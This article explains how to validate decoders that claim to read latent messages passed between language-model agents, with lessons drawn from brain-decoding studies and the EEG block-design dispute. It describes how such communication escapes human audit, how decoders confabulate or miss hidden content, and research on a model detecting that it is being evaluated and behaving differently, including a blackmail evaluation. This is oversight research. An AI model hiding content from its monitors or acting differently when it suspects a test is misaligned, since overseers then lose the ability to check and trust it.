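# How to validate a decoder that claims to read another model's latent messages

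## Latent messages, the tools that read them, and what such a tool may claim

Large language models increasingly work in groups. A developer gives several copies of a model different instructions, so that one plans, another criticises and a third carries out the plan. Each copy with its instructions is called an agent. Agents usually write to one another in ordinary language, which leaves a record that a person can read. Since 2023, researchers have built systems in which one model, the sender, instead sends another, the receiver, a set of continuous vectors from the sender's computation. This set of vectors is called a latent message, and a person looking at it sees only a long list of numbers.

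A decoder is a tool that takes such a message, or a vector from inside a single model, and returns a label, an answer or a text. Its output for one message is a reading. Many decoders contain a language model of their own, which will produce fluent, plausible sentences from almost any input, including an empty one. A convincing reading is therefore poor evidence that the decoder works. Validating a decoder means finding out how much its readings depend on the message, and what an overseer (the person or program responsible for checking the agents) may conclude from them.

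### One pair of agents, three carriers

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication*, built a simple pair of agents. The sender and receiver are both copies of Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight language model. Both get a public text. The sender also gets log records containing private facts, which the receiver can learn only through the sender's message. The sender processes all of this, passes its key-value cache to the receiver, and publishes a short statement in words. The receiver then answers a question from the public text and the cache. When the researchers changed one private fact, the probability that the receiver assigned to the target answer moved by 13.8 percentage points, so the cache carried some information about that fact.

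A model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has a vector of numbers, called its activation or hidden state. The layer computes a "key" and a "value" from that vector, which the model uses to attend to that token when processing later ones. The model stores the keys and values in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. A second copy of the model that receives this cache can continue as if it had processed the sender's text itself.

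Caches are the richest of the three carriers now in use. The simplest is the probability-weighted embedding, which Pham, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Let Models Speak Ciphers*, introduced for debates between models under the name CIPHER. An embedding is the vector that stands for a token at the model's input. At each step a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then normally picks one token and forgets the rest. CIPHER sends the average of all the embeddings, weighted by those probabilities:

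$$\bar{e} = \sum_i p_i \, e_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ and $e_i$ its embedding. In the example that Pham and colleagues give, a model wrongly settles on the digit 9 when the right digit was 6. The written message would contain only the 9, while the averaged vector keeps some trace of the 6.

Hidden states carry more, because they come from the end of the computation and reflect the whole context. Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, pass them from a planning agent to an acting agent that carries out simulated household tasks. Their system, Interlat, takes the planner's last-layer hidden state just before each token of its plan, rescales the sequence with a small trained adapter, and places it in the actor's input between two marker tokens. The planner still writes out its plan in this version, so an overseer could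 read that instead of the vectors. In a compressed version, the planner feeds its own hidden states back to itself and produces as few as 8 vectors without writing any words, which leaves an overseer only the vectors to read.

LatentMAS combines this kind of wordless computation with the cache. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a chain in which a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work in turn. Each agent feeds its last hidden state back in as its next input for up to 80 steps, then passes its cache for every layer to the next agent, which prepends it to its own. Only the solver writes text. *SkillMem* (2026), which builds on LatentMAS, describes each agent's cache as the context inherited from earlier agents plus the states that the agent added. So a decoder that recovers the planner's idea from the refiner's message has not necessarily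 read anything that the refiner contributed.

Those agents share one model, whereas *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) connects different models, such as a programming model and a writing model, by training a small network to convert one model's cache and add it to the other's. Because both models process the same input, a decoder applied to the combined cache may pick up the receiver's own processing of the question. A tester therefore has to state whether the decoder is given the sender's cache before conversion or the receiver's cache after the two are combined.

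### What developers gain and what an overseer loses

The usual argument for latent messages is that they can carry more information than text. In *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of the field, Liu (2026) puts the information in one written token at no more than 15 to 17 bits and the raw capacity of one hidden state at over 40,000 bits. This comparison overstates the advantage of hidden states, because the larger figure counts the bits available to store numbers, not the information a model puts into them, and because a written message can run to many tokens, as Liu acknowledges.

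Time savings are easier to demonstrate. In *HyLaT* (Mou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), three small agents debated questions over two rounds. Agents trained to write in ordinary language generated 505 tokens per question and took 5.47 seconds. Agents trained on the same data to exchange only vectors until the final answer needed 57 tokens and 0.70 seconds, and their average accuracy was about two points lower (56.2% against 58.4%). In the same comparison, CIPHER was only slightly faster than untrained text debate (11.58 seconds against 13.15), as expected, since it still produces one vector in place of each word. Zou and colleagues report that LatentMAS generates 71 to 84% fewer tokens than the same agents writing text and runs about four times as fast, with accuracy up to 14.6% higher. Fu and colleagues report that Cache-to-Cache runs two and a half times as fast as text exchange, with accuracy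 about 3 to 5% higher.

Latent messages are harder to oversee than written ones. Liu points out that a written exchange doubles as an audit log and a place to look for bugs. Vectors provide no such log, and nobody can make one by inspecting the numbers one at a time, because a single dimension of a hidden state seldom corresponds to anything a person would recognise. *The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls the format "machine-native" for this reason.

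Pham and colleagues argued that people do not necessarily need to understand the intermediate debate, and that anyone who wants to can replace each vector with the nearest word in the vocabulary. But doing so discards the probabilities of the other words, which were the reason for sending a vector. Mou and colleagues propose a compromise in which agents write their conclusions in words and send their explanations as six vectors. An overseer can then read the conclusions but not the reasons behind them, which are often what the overseer wants to check.

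### How the decoders work

The oldest kind of decoder is the linear probe, which takes an activation as input and outputs a label or a probability for one property, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. To train it, a researcher collects activations from texts labelled for that property and fits a weighted sum of the activation vector's entries that separates the two groups. Each new property needs a new probe. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that probing flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a rich catalogue of information present in model activations. They add that researchers must be careful about what they conclude from the presence of that information.

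The logit lens needs no training. A language model ends with a matrix that converts the last layer's activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the logit lens applies the same matrix to an activation from an earlier layer. A tuned version first learns a correction for each layer. Both versions output a ranked list of single tokens with scores rather than a sentence, so the user has to guess how the tokens fit together.

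Patchscopes uses the model itself to interpret an activation. The user writes a prompt that elicits a description, replaces the vector at one position with the activation, and lets the model continue the text. This again requires no training. However, the model may never have processed a mid-layer activation in that position, and its continuation depends on what it has learned about language as well as on the inserted vector.

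Question-answering readers add training to this idea. LatentQA runs the target model on conversations containing a hidden instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and saves the activations. A model that can see the instruction writes answers to questions about the target's behaviour. LatentQA then fine-tunes a decoder to give those answers from the activations and the question alone.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, widened the recipe to about a million training examples. The oracle's prompt contains the number of the layer, a row of placeholder tokens and a question in plain English. At each placeholder the researchers add the saved activation $v$ to the oracle's own early-layer vector $h$:

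$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The fraction keeps the direction of $v$ and discards its length, so the oracle never receives anything that a model encodes in the length of a vector. Besides the questions about hidden instructions, the training includes yes-or-no questions about texts and a task of predicting up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activation. This last task teaches the oracle to recover source text, so a correct answer may come from the recovered text rather than from any conclusion that the target model had reached about it.

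All question-answering readers depend on somebody knowing the right answers for the training set. Natural language autoencoders avoid this. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start from two copies of the target model. One, the verbaliser, takes an activation $h$ and writes a text $z$. The other, the reconstructor, takes only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average squared distance

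$$\lVert h - AR(z) \rVert^2$$

where $AR(z)$ is the reconstructor's attempt. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the work, describes it as a round trip: an explanation counts as good if it leads back to an accurate copy of the original. The reconstruction score is the share of the variation among activations that survives the trip, with 0 for a reconstructor that always returns the average activation and 1 for a perfect copy.

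This objective does not require the text to be true or even readable, so training could in principle produce a private code shared by the two models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevent this mainly by training the verbaliser, before the main training, to imitate summaries, written by another model, of the text leading up to each activation. Afterwards, they penalise it for drifting too far from that starting point. The imitation stage alone brings the reconstruction score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and the main training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The output is therefore readable because of the imitation stage and the penalty, and the reconstruction score does not measure readability.

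The last kind of decoder chooses among given answers instead of writing its own. The Calibrated Latent Reader, which Wang and colleagues built for their pair of agents, receives a message, a question and a fixed list of candidate answers. A small transformer scores each candidate against the message without access to the other candidates, then converts the scores into probabilities. The researchers train it on messages whose right answers they know. Because the reader can only choose from the list, it cannot invent details or report anything the list leaves out. It also works from a reduced copy of the cache, which keeps only four layers, averages them over groups of tokens and compresses each group to 512 numbers per layer.

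### Evidence from single models, and from brains

Of these decoders, only the Calibrated Latent Reader comes with a test on caches that one agent passed to another. That test used synthetic messages, and the sender and receiver were the same model. The other decoders were developed to examine a single model. Karvonen and colleagues train each oracle on the activations of one base model and use it on that model or on fine-tuned variants of it. A natural language autoencoder is specific to one layer of one model.

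Their track record carries over only partly to latent messages. A LatentMAS message consists of keys and values from every layer, but an oracle is built to read the activation at one layer. A tester can instead read the receiver's activations after it has processed the message, but that reading describes the receiver's state, not the message as sent. The wordless steps cause a further mismatch, because oracles and autoencoders learn from activations produced by ordinary text, whereas much of a LatentMAS or compressed Interlat message comes from hidden states fed back as inputs. Zou and colleagues expected such inputs to be unusual even for the model that produced them, so they added a correction matrix. Accuracy figures from single-model studies are thus at best a rough guide to how decoders will perform on latent messages. The decoder failures in those studies are a much better guide, because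 a decoder can guess fluently or recover answers from source text wherever the vector came from.

Brain decoding has faced the same problem for longer. Neuroscientists record a signal with thousands of dimensions and pass it to a decoder, which often includes a powerful generator of text or images. The decoder produces a sentence or picture that is supposed to match what a person heard, saw or imagined. Nobody can look up an imagined sentence to check the result, and the generator can produce a convincing one with little help from the signal. Anthropic compares activations to neural activity because both encode thoughts and are hard to read, but language models are easier to test than brains. A person never has exactly the same thought twice, and no experimenter can copy a brain or overwrite one fact in it. A tester of language models can run experiments that neuroscientists can only approximate,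 such as rerunning the sender on the same input, changing one word, or saving the message, editing it and giving both versions to identical receivers. The tester does have to keep the numerical settings fixed. When Wang and colleagues ran one small model on 1,319 arithmetic problems in two number formats, its answers agreed on only 1,249.

### Six claims

A developer who says that a decoder "reads" latent messages may mean any of six things. To distinguish them, suppose the sender's private log records that pump 4 failed on Tuesday. The receiver has a public list of six pumps and must choose one to shut down. The decoder's reading is "Pump 4 failed on Tuesday because of a worn seal."

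1. **The message carries information about X.** From the cache alone, some tool can pick out the failed pump more often than guessing would.
2. **The reading depends on the message.** Swap in the cache from a case where pump 2 failed, and the reading names pump 2.
3. **The reading tells the overseer something not available otherwise.** With the public list and the sender's written output, but no decoder, the overseer could not have named pump 4.
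4. **The specific statements in the reading are true.** The log does record a failure on Tuesday, and it does give a worn seal as the cause.
5. **The receiver uses that content.** Change the pump number in the message and nothing else, and the receiver shuts down a different pump.
6. **What the reading leaves out is not in the message.** The reading mentions no password, and the cache contains none.

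Information theory makes two of these claims more precise. Let $I(X; M \mid P)$ be the amount by which the message $M$ reduces uncertainty about the fact $X$ for someone who already knows the public text $P$. Claim 1 is that $I(X; M \mid P) > 0$. Claim 3 is that $I(X; R \mid O) > 0$, where $R$ is the reading and $O$ is everything else the overseer has. If $O$ includes the sender's log, the overseer already knows $X$, so $I(X; R \mid O)$ is zero however good the decoder is. Claim 3 can therefore be true for an overseer who sees only the public text but false for a colleague who has the log.

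Success on one item in the list does not make success on the next nearly certain.

If a probe easily recovers the pump number from a cache, the message carries that information, but the decoder under test may still be ignoring it. If pump 4 failed in most of the logs that the decoder saw in training, it can write "pump 4" every time, be right more often than not, and write the same words when the tester blanks out the cache. A decoder's prior is what it would say with no information from the message, and a strong prior can be mistaken for reading the message. Even the probe's success needs careful wording, because a tool can draw a conclusion that the model did not. Anthropic's summary of the Activation Oracle work gives the hypothetical example of a model whose activations contain various clues about a user that the model has not put together. An oracle could learn to combine those clues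 itself and report that the user is Irish.

An overseer may learn nothing new from a decoder even if its reading follows the message faithfully, changing from pump 4 to pump 2 whenever the message does. A LatentMAS cache holds the sender's input as well as its later computation, so a decoder can do well by recovering the log the sender was given. If the overseer already has that log, they could find the same information by searching it for the word "failed".

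Suppose instead that the log is unavailable and that "pump 4" is both new to the overseer and correct. The worn seal could still be made up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their autoencoders tend to get the theme right and the details wrong. For example, given a text about a historical dynasty, an explanation may name a king whom the text never mentions. Such a fluent, on-topic falsehood is called a confabulation. It is more dangerous than obvious nonsense because the true part of the reading makes the false part credible.

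Even if every statement in the reading is true (pump 4, Tuesday, worn seal), the receiver may have used none of it. For example, the public list might mark one pump as overdue for replacement, and the receiver might pick that pump whatever the cache contains. In that case, the reading would be accurate but would not explain the receiver's decision. An improvement in the receiver's answers would not show that it used a particular fact either, because a cache can help for unrelated reasons. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026) separates the value of the sender's private content from the generic value of receiving its computation, and finds some of each.

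Finally, suppose the decoder correctly reports the pump number that the receiver acts on. The log might also have contained a password, and the cache might carry it. A question-answering reader will not report the password unless someone knows to ask about it, which Anthropic lists among the limits of its oracles. A reader that works from a reduced copy of the message may miss the password whatever it is asked. Wang and colleagues prove that when a decoder sees a message only through a linear compression, any change that the compression cancels out leaves the reading unchanged, so a message with the password and one without it can produce the same reading.

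## Building test messages whose content is known

Overseers need a decoder to read messages whose content nobody knows, but testers can score it only on messages with known content. Every validation therefore assumes that the test messages resemble the real ones in whatever respect the decoder relies on. How far that assumption holds depends on how the tester builds the test messages.

Neuroscientists who decode inner speech, the words a person says silently, usually avoid this difficulty by telling the person what to think. In *Learning to operate an imagined speech Brain-Computer Interface* (Bhadra, Giraud and Marchesotti, 2025), 15 volunteers imagined repeating whichever of two syllables appeared on a screen while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity (EEG). The score was the percentage of the decoder's outputs that matched the syllable on the screen. If a volunteer's mind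 wandered to the other syllable and the decoder correctly detected it, that output would count as an error.

### From cued sentences to private thoughts

Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, tested a much larger vocabulary and also studied uncued inner speech. Their four participants, paralysed to varying degrees by motor neurone disease or a stroke, had electrodes implanted in the motor cortex, which controls movement. In the simplest task, a participant saw one of seven short words and then said it silently. For one participant, T12, the decoder identified 72.6% of the silent words, compared with 14.3% expected by chance and 97.9% when she tried to say them aloud. The words had no sounds in common. A decoder could have told them apart by length alone, so the researchers chose words of similar duration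 and checked that the remaining differences in duration did not explain the results.

Three of the participants then silently spoke whole sentences from a screen while a decoder wrote them out in real time. Kunz and colleagues measured the word error rate, which is the number of words the decoder added, dropped or got wrong, divided by the number of words in the cued sentence. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the error rates were 14%, 24% and 33%. With 125,000 words, which two participants tried, they ranged from 26% to 54%, in sessions of 15 to 29 sentences each. The participants were silently repeating sentences that the researchers had picked, which a headline could omit if it reported the 26% error rate as "74% accurate".

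To get closer to private speech, the researchers designed tasks that people tend to talk themselves through. T12 memorised a row of three arrows and then moved a joystick in those directions. Nobody told her to use words, but the researchers expected her to rehearse something like "up, right, up". They trained decoders to distinguish pairs of sequences that differed in one position, such as up-right-up and down-right-up. The decoders performed better than chance at all three positions.

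The signal might have reflected planned hand movements instead. So T12 also did a task with a single arrow and another in which she copied a line drawing. Both required hand movements but gave her less reason to use words, and the decoders did no better than chance on either. When the researchers later told her to memorise the arrows either in words or as a picture, decoding was better with words. A second participant showed a weaker effect, and only once it was time to move.

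Two participants also counted shapes of a given colour in a grid. For this task the researchers restricted the decoder to number words. The evidence was that the numbers rose during a trial, even though the decoder chose each one independently of its neighbours. Producing numbers was not evidence in itself, because the decoder could produce nothing else. With its normal large vocabulary, it produced an average of only 0.45 numbers per trial for one participant and 2.0 for the other, although each grid held 10 to 20 shapes to count.

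Finally, Kunz and colleagues asked participants to think freely about something, such as a favourite film quote. The decoder produced more words than when the same people tried to clear their minds, but the researchers describe the output as "largely gibberish with occasional plausible phrases". They withheld it because they could not tell whether it represented what the participants had thought.

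This supports a much weaker claim about private thought than "mind reading" suggests. A decoder can recover a cooperative person's cued sentences with a fair number of errors, and it can detect traces of silent rehearsal and counting without a cue. Kunz and colleagues state that they could not accurately decode complete, intelligible sentences from free thought. The less the experimenters knew about the content, the weaker their evidence was. They had word error rates for cued sentences, a rising slope for counting, and only a count of words for free thought. A developer who quotes a decoder's accuracy on planted facts as its accuracy on a sender's plans would overstate the evidence in the same way as the "mind reading" headline.

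### A target that nobody observes

Even a cue does not reveal the thought itself. Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026), in *Seeing Without Seeing*, review attempts to reconstruct pictures that people imagine, and they call the cue a proxy target. The experimenter knows which word or picture served as the cue but never observes the imagined picture. Let $\hat{I}$ be the decoder's picture, $I_c$ the cue picture and $s$ what the person imagined. For any measure of distance $d$,

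$$\lvert d(\hat{I}, I_c) - d(\hat{I}, s) \rvert \le d(I_c, s)$$

So the score against the cue can be wrong by as much as the distance between the cue and the imagined picture, and nobody can measure that distance. Zhang and colleagues stress that this error is a bias, so it does not average out. Someone who sees a photograph of a red bicycle but always imagines their own blue one will produce the same error on every trial.

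The size of the problem depends on where the imagined picture comes from. The review distinguishes three cases, each with a counterpart in latent messages.

| Case | Imagined picture | Latent message | What the tester knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding | A picture shown moments earlier | A fact in text that the sender has just read | The exact text |
| Recalling | A picture learned before the session | A fact that the sender learned in training and that is absent from its prompt | The training text |
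| Generating | A picture made up from a word or description | A plan, inference or suspicion that the sender formed itself | At most, what the sender should have concluded |

Holding is the easiest case to score but provides the least evidence about imagination. In the largest public EEG dataset on imagery, participants see a picture for four seconds before each four-second imagery period, so the recording mixes imagination with memory of the picture. A key-value cache that includes the sender's log has the same problem. Wang and colleagues tested their Calibrated Latent Reader on synthetic messages. A reader given only the part of the cache that came from the relevant log record recovered the private value 99.9% of the time, but accuracy fell to 2.5% without that part. The reader was evidently finding a stored record, so this result is not evidence that it could read a conclusion the sender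 had drawn.

To build a message that contains a recalled fact, the tester trains the sender on the fact and then leaves it out of the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a model that other researchers had trained on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study described biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Autoencoder explanations sometimes named the study even when the prompt was as general as "What is your hidden goal?"

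However, the verbaliser that wrote those explanations started as a copy of the same model, so it already had the fact in its weights. A tester can avoid this by building the decoder from a copy of the sender made before the fact was added. This may work, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report good transfer between fine-tuned versions of a model, though they did not study that transfer carefully.

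Generated content matters most to an overseer and is the hardest to score. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, every reconstruction scored against an image was of a recalled picture. They suggest three ways to make generated pictures scorable, all of which carry over to latent messages:

- The experimenter can build the cue from familiar parts, such as a red circle above a blue square, so that a rule determines the right picture. A tester can likewise give the sender two records that together imply a conclusion stated in neither.
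- The person can draw or describe the picture afterwards. A tester can ask the sender in words what it concluded. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the question itself may prompt a model to put clues together for the first time, and that the answer may be dishonest.
- The experimenter can repeat a cue and check whether reconstructions from one person resemble each other more than they resemble other people's. A tester can do this with repeated runs of different senders, which checks for consistency but not for truth.

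A decoder that does well on held text may do poorly on generated content, just as picture decoders lose accuracy when they move from seen to imagined pictures, so a tester should report the three cases separately.

### Planting a fact and making its twin

The first test messages should carry facts that the sender reads, because the tester then knows the right answer exactly. The facts should be impossible to guess. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* describes a good design in which only the sender is given a registry of four lines, each pairing a made-up seven-letter name with a made-up signal word (for example, "invyqqz" with "zevrlel"). The receiver has to pick which of four names, labelled A to D, goes with a given word. The experiment generates new strings each time, so no model is likely to have seen the pairings in training. With the cache from the right registry, the receiver, a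 copy of Qwen3-8B, answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. With a cache from a registry in the same format that did not contain the answer, it got 23 to 25% right, about what guessing would give.

Real-world facts are easier to guess. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) used science questions that each rest on two facts, and gave one fact to the sender and the other to the receiver. The receiver answered 80.8% of the questions correctly with the correct message, but still answered 46.8% correctly with a message from a different question.

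Few real messages look like a list of made-up strings, so *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* also presents the pairings in four-sentence paragraphs of ordinary prose. The receiver again answered every question correctly, although the paragraphs still came from a generator rather than a human author.

The next step is to give each episode a twin that is identical except for the planted fact. An episode is one complete run, consisting of the texts, the message and the questions about it. Twins are needed because messages differ much more by topic than by any single fact. When Wang and colleagues plotted the raw cache features of 600 original messages and 600 that differed from them in one fact, the features clustered by topic, with the two versions mixed together. A decoder that picks up only the topic can give readings that sound well informed, but it cannot tell twins apart. The arrow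 sequences in the inner-speech study followed the same logic.

Everything else about the two runs must also match, including hardware and number format. Kunz and colleagues first recorded attempted and silent speech in separate blocks. They could not tell whether a difference in average firing rates was real or due to slow drift in the recordings, so they ran a new experiment with the two kinds of trial shuffled together. A tester who produces all the messages for one fact on Monday and all those for another on Tuesday, after a software update, would have the same problem.

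Each planted value also needs to appear equally often with every topic, text length and position in the text. It helps if all the values split into the same number of tokens, because otherwise the caches will differ in length and a decoder could identify the value from the length. The prose version of the registry test matches token positions for this reason.

The fact must also stay out of all public text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports that a model given only the input text matched or beat activation readers on standard tests, so a high score is little evidence of decoding when the text contains the answer. Testers are most likely to miss leaks in the sender's own public statement, which may change in tone or wording after the sender has read the fact. To address this, Wang and colleagues used the same three sentence templates for all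 classes of message. A version of their reader given the question but no message got 25.3% of the private values right. A tester can run a similar check by giving a strong language model everything public, including file names and the order of the answer options, and asking it for the fact.

The next step is to check that the fact reached the message. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* first checks that the receiver can answer the question when given the fact in plain words. In a test of Cache-to-Cache, which converts one model's cache for use by another, receivers given the fact in words answered at least 498 of 500 questions correctly in every run. With the sender's converted cache, they answered only 114 to 117 correctly, about the same as with a cache from another example (104 to 126). If a decoder fails on messages like these, the fact may not have been there to find. But the fact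 could also be present in a form that the receiver cannot use, so a probe trained to find it in the message is a more direct check.

### An example with four codes

Suppose a sender reads the handover notes at a depot and a receiver has to open a parcel locker. The locker opens with one of four made-up words: KELVO, MIRAT, DUSEN or POBAL. All four split into the same number of tokens. The public text lists the day's deliveries and the four possible words in shuffled order. Only the sender's private notes show which word is right.

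The tester writes 48 base episodes, four for each combination of four settings (a depot, a clinic, a school and a harbour) and three lengths. Each base episode then gets four versions, one for each code, which makes 192 messages. Here are the results for one base episode with two imaginary decoders:

| Code in the private notes | Public text | Decoder A | Decoder B |
|---|---|---|---|
| KELVO | Same in all four | KELVO | MIRAT |
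| MIRAT | Same in all four | MIRAT | MIRAT |
| DUSEN | Same in all four | DUSEN | MIRAT |
| POBAL | Same in all four | MIRAT | MIRAT |

Decoder B detects that this is a harbour episode and always outputs MIRAT for harbours. The four versions differ only in the code, so any decoder that relies only on what they share must give the same answer all four times. It will be right exactly once, so it will score 25% over the whole set, however strong its prior. If the tester had instead used MIRAT in 70% of the harbour episodes, B would have scored 70% on them without reading any of the codes.

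Scoring by pairs separates the decoders further. The four versions form six pairs of twins. Decoder A gets both members right in three of the six pairs, and Decoder B in none. A decoder that picked a code at random each time would get both right in one pair out of sixteen on average.

A small change lets the same episodes test content that the sender has to work out. The private notes list all four codes, one for each day from Monday to Thursday, and a separate line gives the delivery day. The twins differ only in that day. Every code appears in every version, so a decoder no longer gains an advantage by detecting a code in the cache. But a decoder that recovers the full notes could still look up the right code on its own, so success alone would not show that it had read the sender's conclusion.

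### Content that cannot be planted

Testers cannot use private notes to plant some of the things an overseer most wants to know about. One is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may lead it to behave better than it would in real use. If a tester writes "this is a test" in the sender's notes, the decoder may find only that sentence, not the awareness itself. The alternative, validation by manipulation, is to change something that should make the model more or less suspicious, predict which way the readings will move, and see whether they do. The inner-speech researchers did this when they told T12 to memorise arrows in words or as a picture.

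Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the method to Claude Opus 4.6. From each transcript they picked 50 random tokens in the model's responses and had the autoencoder write an explanation for each. Another model graded whether each explanation referred to a test, and a transcript counted as aware if any of its 50 explanations did. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%.

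They tried three manipulations:

- They compared 16 evaluations with real use. More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware in 10 of the evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never voiced any suspicion. Among 50 transcripts from the coding tool Claude Code, which served as controls, 2 counted as aware. Both turned out to be conversations about designing evaluations.
- They steered the model, which means adding a vector to its activations as it runs. They made the vector from the difference between activations on a prompt that said the model was being tested and on a matched prompt that did not. In all six evaluations they tried, adding the vector increased the share of aware transcripts and subtracting it reduced the share.
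- They had Claude rewrite the user prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, for instance by turning an exam question into a request from someone in a laboratory. The share of aware transcripts fell or stayed the same in all 11, though several of the differences were within the noise.

The 97% agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because one mistaken grade in 50 is enough to flag a transcript. If the grader wrongly flagged 3% of ordinary explanations, independently of one another, it would flag

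$$1 - 0.97^{50} \approx 78\%$$

of ordinary transcripts. It flagged 4% of the coding transcripts, so its false alarms must be much rarer than that. The controls are therefore better evidence than the agreement figure, though 50 transcripts are not many. Two out of 50 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation that scored just above 5% may not differ from ordinary use at all.

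Readings that move as predicted show that the decoder responds to something the manipulation changed, which rules out a decoder that mentions tests at a fixed rate regardless of its input. They do not show that the readings track the model's suspicion, because the manipulations change other things too. Exam questions are often recognizable from their wording, and rewriting them changes that wording. A decoder that recovers part of the text could mention tests because the text resembles one. One explanation that counted as showing test awareness reads "Consistent with swebench task format" (SWE-bench is a coding benchmark), which could equally describe the text or the model's thought.

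Steering is better in this respect because it doesn't change the prompt. But it can change what the model writes, and it puts a "testing" vector directly into the activations. A decoder may report that vector correctly without being able to detect suspicion that arises naturally.

The results also don't show how suspicious the model was. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that an awareness score of 20% does not mean the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time, and that the rule of letting any one of 50 tokens count is arbitrary. In an evaluation that tests whether the model will resort to blackmail, the model wrote about its suspicion more often than the readings detected it. Even the explanations for tokens right next to the written suspicion did not mention it. The researchers recommend using the scores only to compare conditions.

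Someone testing a decoder of latent messages can tighten this design by fixing the sender's public statement in advance and steering the sender only while it produces the message, so that every text is the same between conditions. The tester can also add sham manipulations, either steering with a random vector of the same size or rewriting the task in a different style without making it more realistic. If the readings move as much under the sham as under the real manipulation, they reflect the disturbance or the style, and the predicted movement is not evidence that the decoder reads suspicion.

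## Keeping test data separate and working out what chance looks like

A decoder can memorise the right answers to the messages it trained on, so a tester has to score it on other messages. When there are too few messages to set many aside, testers usually use cross-validation. They divide the messages into, say, five equal parts called folds, train the decoder on four of them and score it on the fifth. They repeat this with a fresh decoder until each fold has been the test set once, then average the five scores. This uses every message for testing without scoring any decoder on messages it trained on.

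The average predicts performance on new messages only if the test fold differs from the training data as much as new messages will. It also needs to be compared with chance, because a decoder that ignores its input will still get some answers right, and may get many right on a short test. A long dispute over one EEG dataset shows how misleading a score can be when the training and test data share more than the researchers intended.

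### Decoding the picture or the time of recording

*Deep Learning Human Mind for Automated Visual Classification* (Spampinato, Palazzo and colleagues, 2016) proposed identifying the object in a photograph from the EEG of the person looking at it. In the version published in 2017, six people each viewed 2,000 photographs, 50 from each of 40 classes such as pandas, pianos and pizzas. The decoder named the right class for 82.9% of the test recordings, compared with the 2.5% expected from guessing. Several teams then used the data, some to generate pictures of what people had supposedly seen.

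The researchers used a block design, showing all 50 photographs of a class in a row for half a second each, then a blank screen for ten seconds, then the next class. They split the recordings by photograph, so no photograph appeared in both the training and test sets. But every test recording came from a 25-second block that had also supplied many training recordings. EEG drifts slowly as electrodes settle and people shift or tire, so two recordings made seconds apart look alike whatever is on the screen. A decoder could therefore identify which block a recording came from and output that block's class.

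Li, Johansen and colleagues (2021), in *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments*, tested this explanation by reanalysing the original data and recording new data in both blocked and random order. Their 2018 preprint, *Training on the test set?*, gives these accuracies for the original network and for a simple linear classifier, with slow drift left in the signal as it had been in the original analysis:

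| Data and test | Original network | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Original data, original split | 93.7% | 94.0% |
| Original data, one random millisecond of each recording | 92.9% | 90.3% |
| Original data, tested on a person absent from training | 2.7% | 3.4% |
| New data, photographs in blocks by class | 63.1% | 100.0% |
| New data, photographs in random order | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| New data in random order, with one arbitrary label per block | 76.7% | 100.0% |

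The classifiers could name a photograph's class from a single millisecond of recording, which is too short to show how a brain processes the photograph over time. Their accuracy fell to chance when the photographs came in random order. In the last test, the researchers took blocks of mixed photographs and gave every recording in a block the same made-up class. The classifiers learned these classes about as well as the real ones, so identifying the block is enough to produce a score like the original.

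The preprint's new data came from one person. The published paper repeats the experiments with six people and finds the same pattern. It also reports that testing on a separate session doesn't solve the problem if the classes appear in the same order both times. Accuracy fell steeply in that case, but it reached chance only when the order changed or the researchers filtered out the drift.

Spampinato and colleagues had also used their EEG codes to help build an image classifier, with good results. Li and colleagues replaced the codes with random vectors that were similar within a class and different between classes. The classifier built with random codes scored 95.9% on 30 image classes, compared with 94.9% for one that used no codes. Good results from a system that includes brain data are therefore not evidence that the brain data contributed.

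The original team, Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues, replied in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020). They conceded that they had left the drift in and that it had inflated their result, but their best network still scored 48.8% on filtered data. They also ran their decoders on the blank screens between blocks. A decoder that relied on timing should label a blank with the class just before or after it. The decoders did so 3.8 to 9.1% of the time, against 5% expected by chance. The team attributed Li and colleagues' results to sessions of over 23 minutes without breaks, compared with about 4 minutes in the original study. They said the longer sessions would make viewers inattentive and let the drift dominate.

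The blank-screen check is sensible, but the rest of the reply is less convincing. The 48.8% comes from the original split, which has data from the same blocks in both the training and test sets. When Palazzo and colleagues applied Li and colleagues' network to their own random-order data, one person at a time, it still learned arbitrary block labels with 19.6% accuracy. With the true labels, every method they tried on that data scored between 2.1% and 3.0%, which is chance level. They argue that random order suppresses the brain's response to the pictures.

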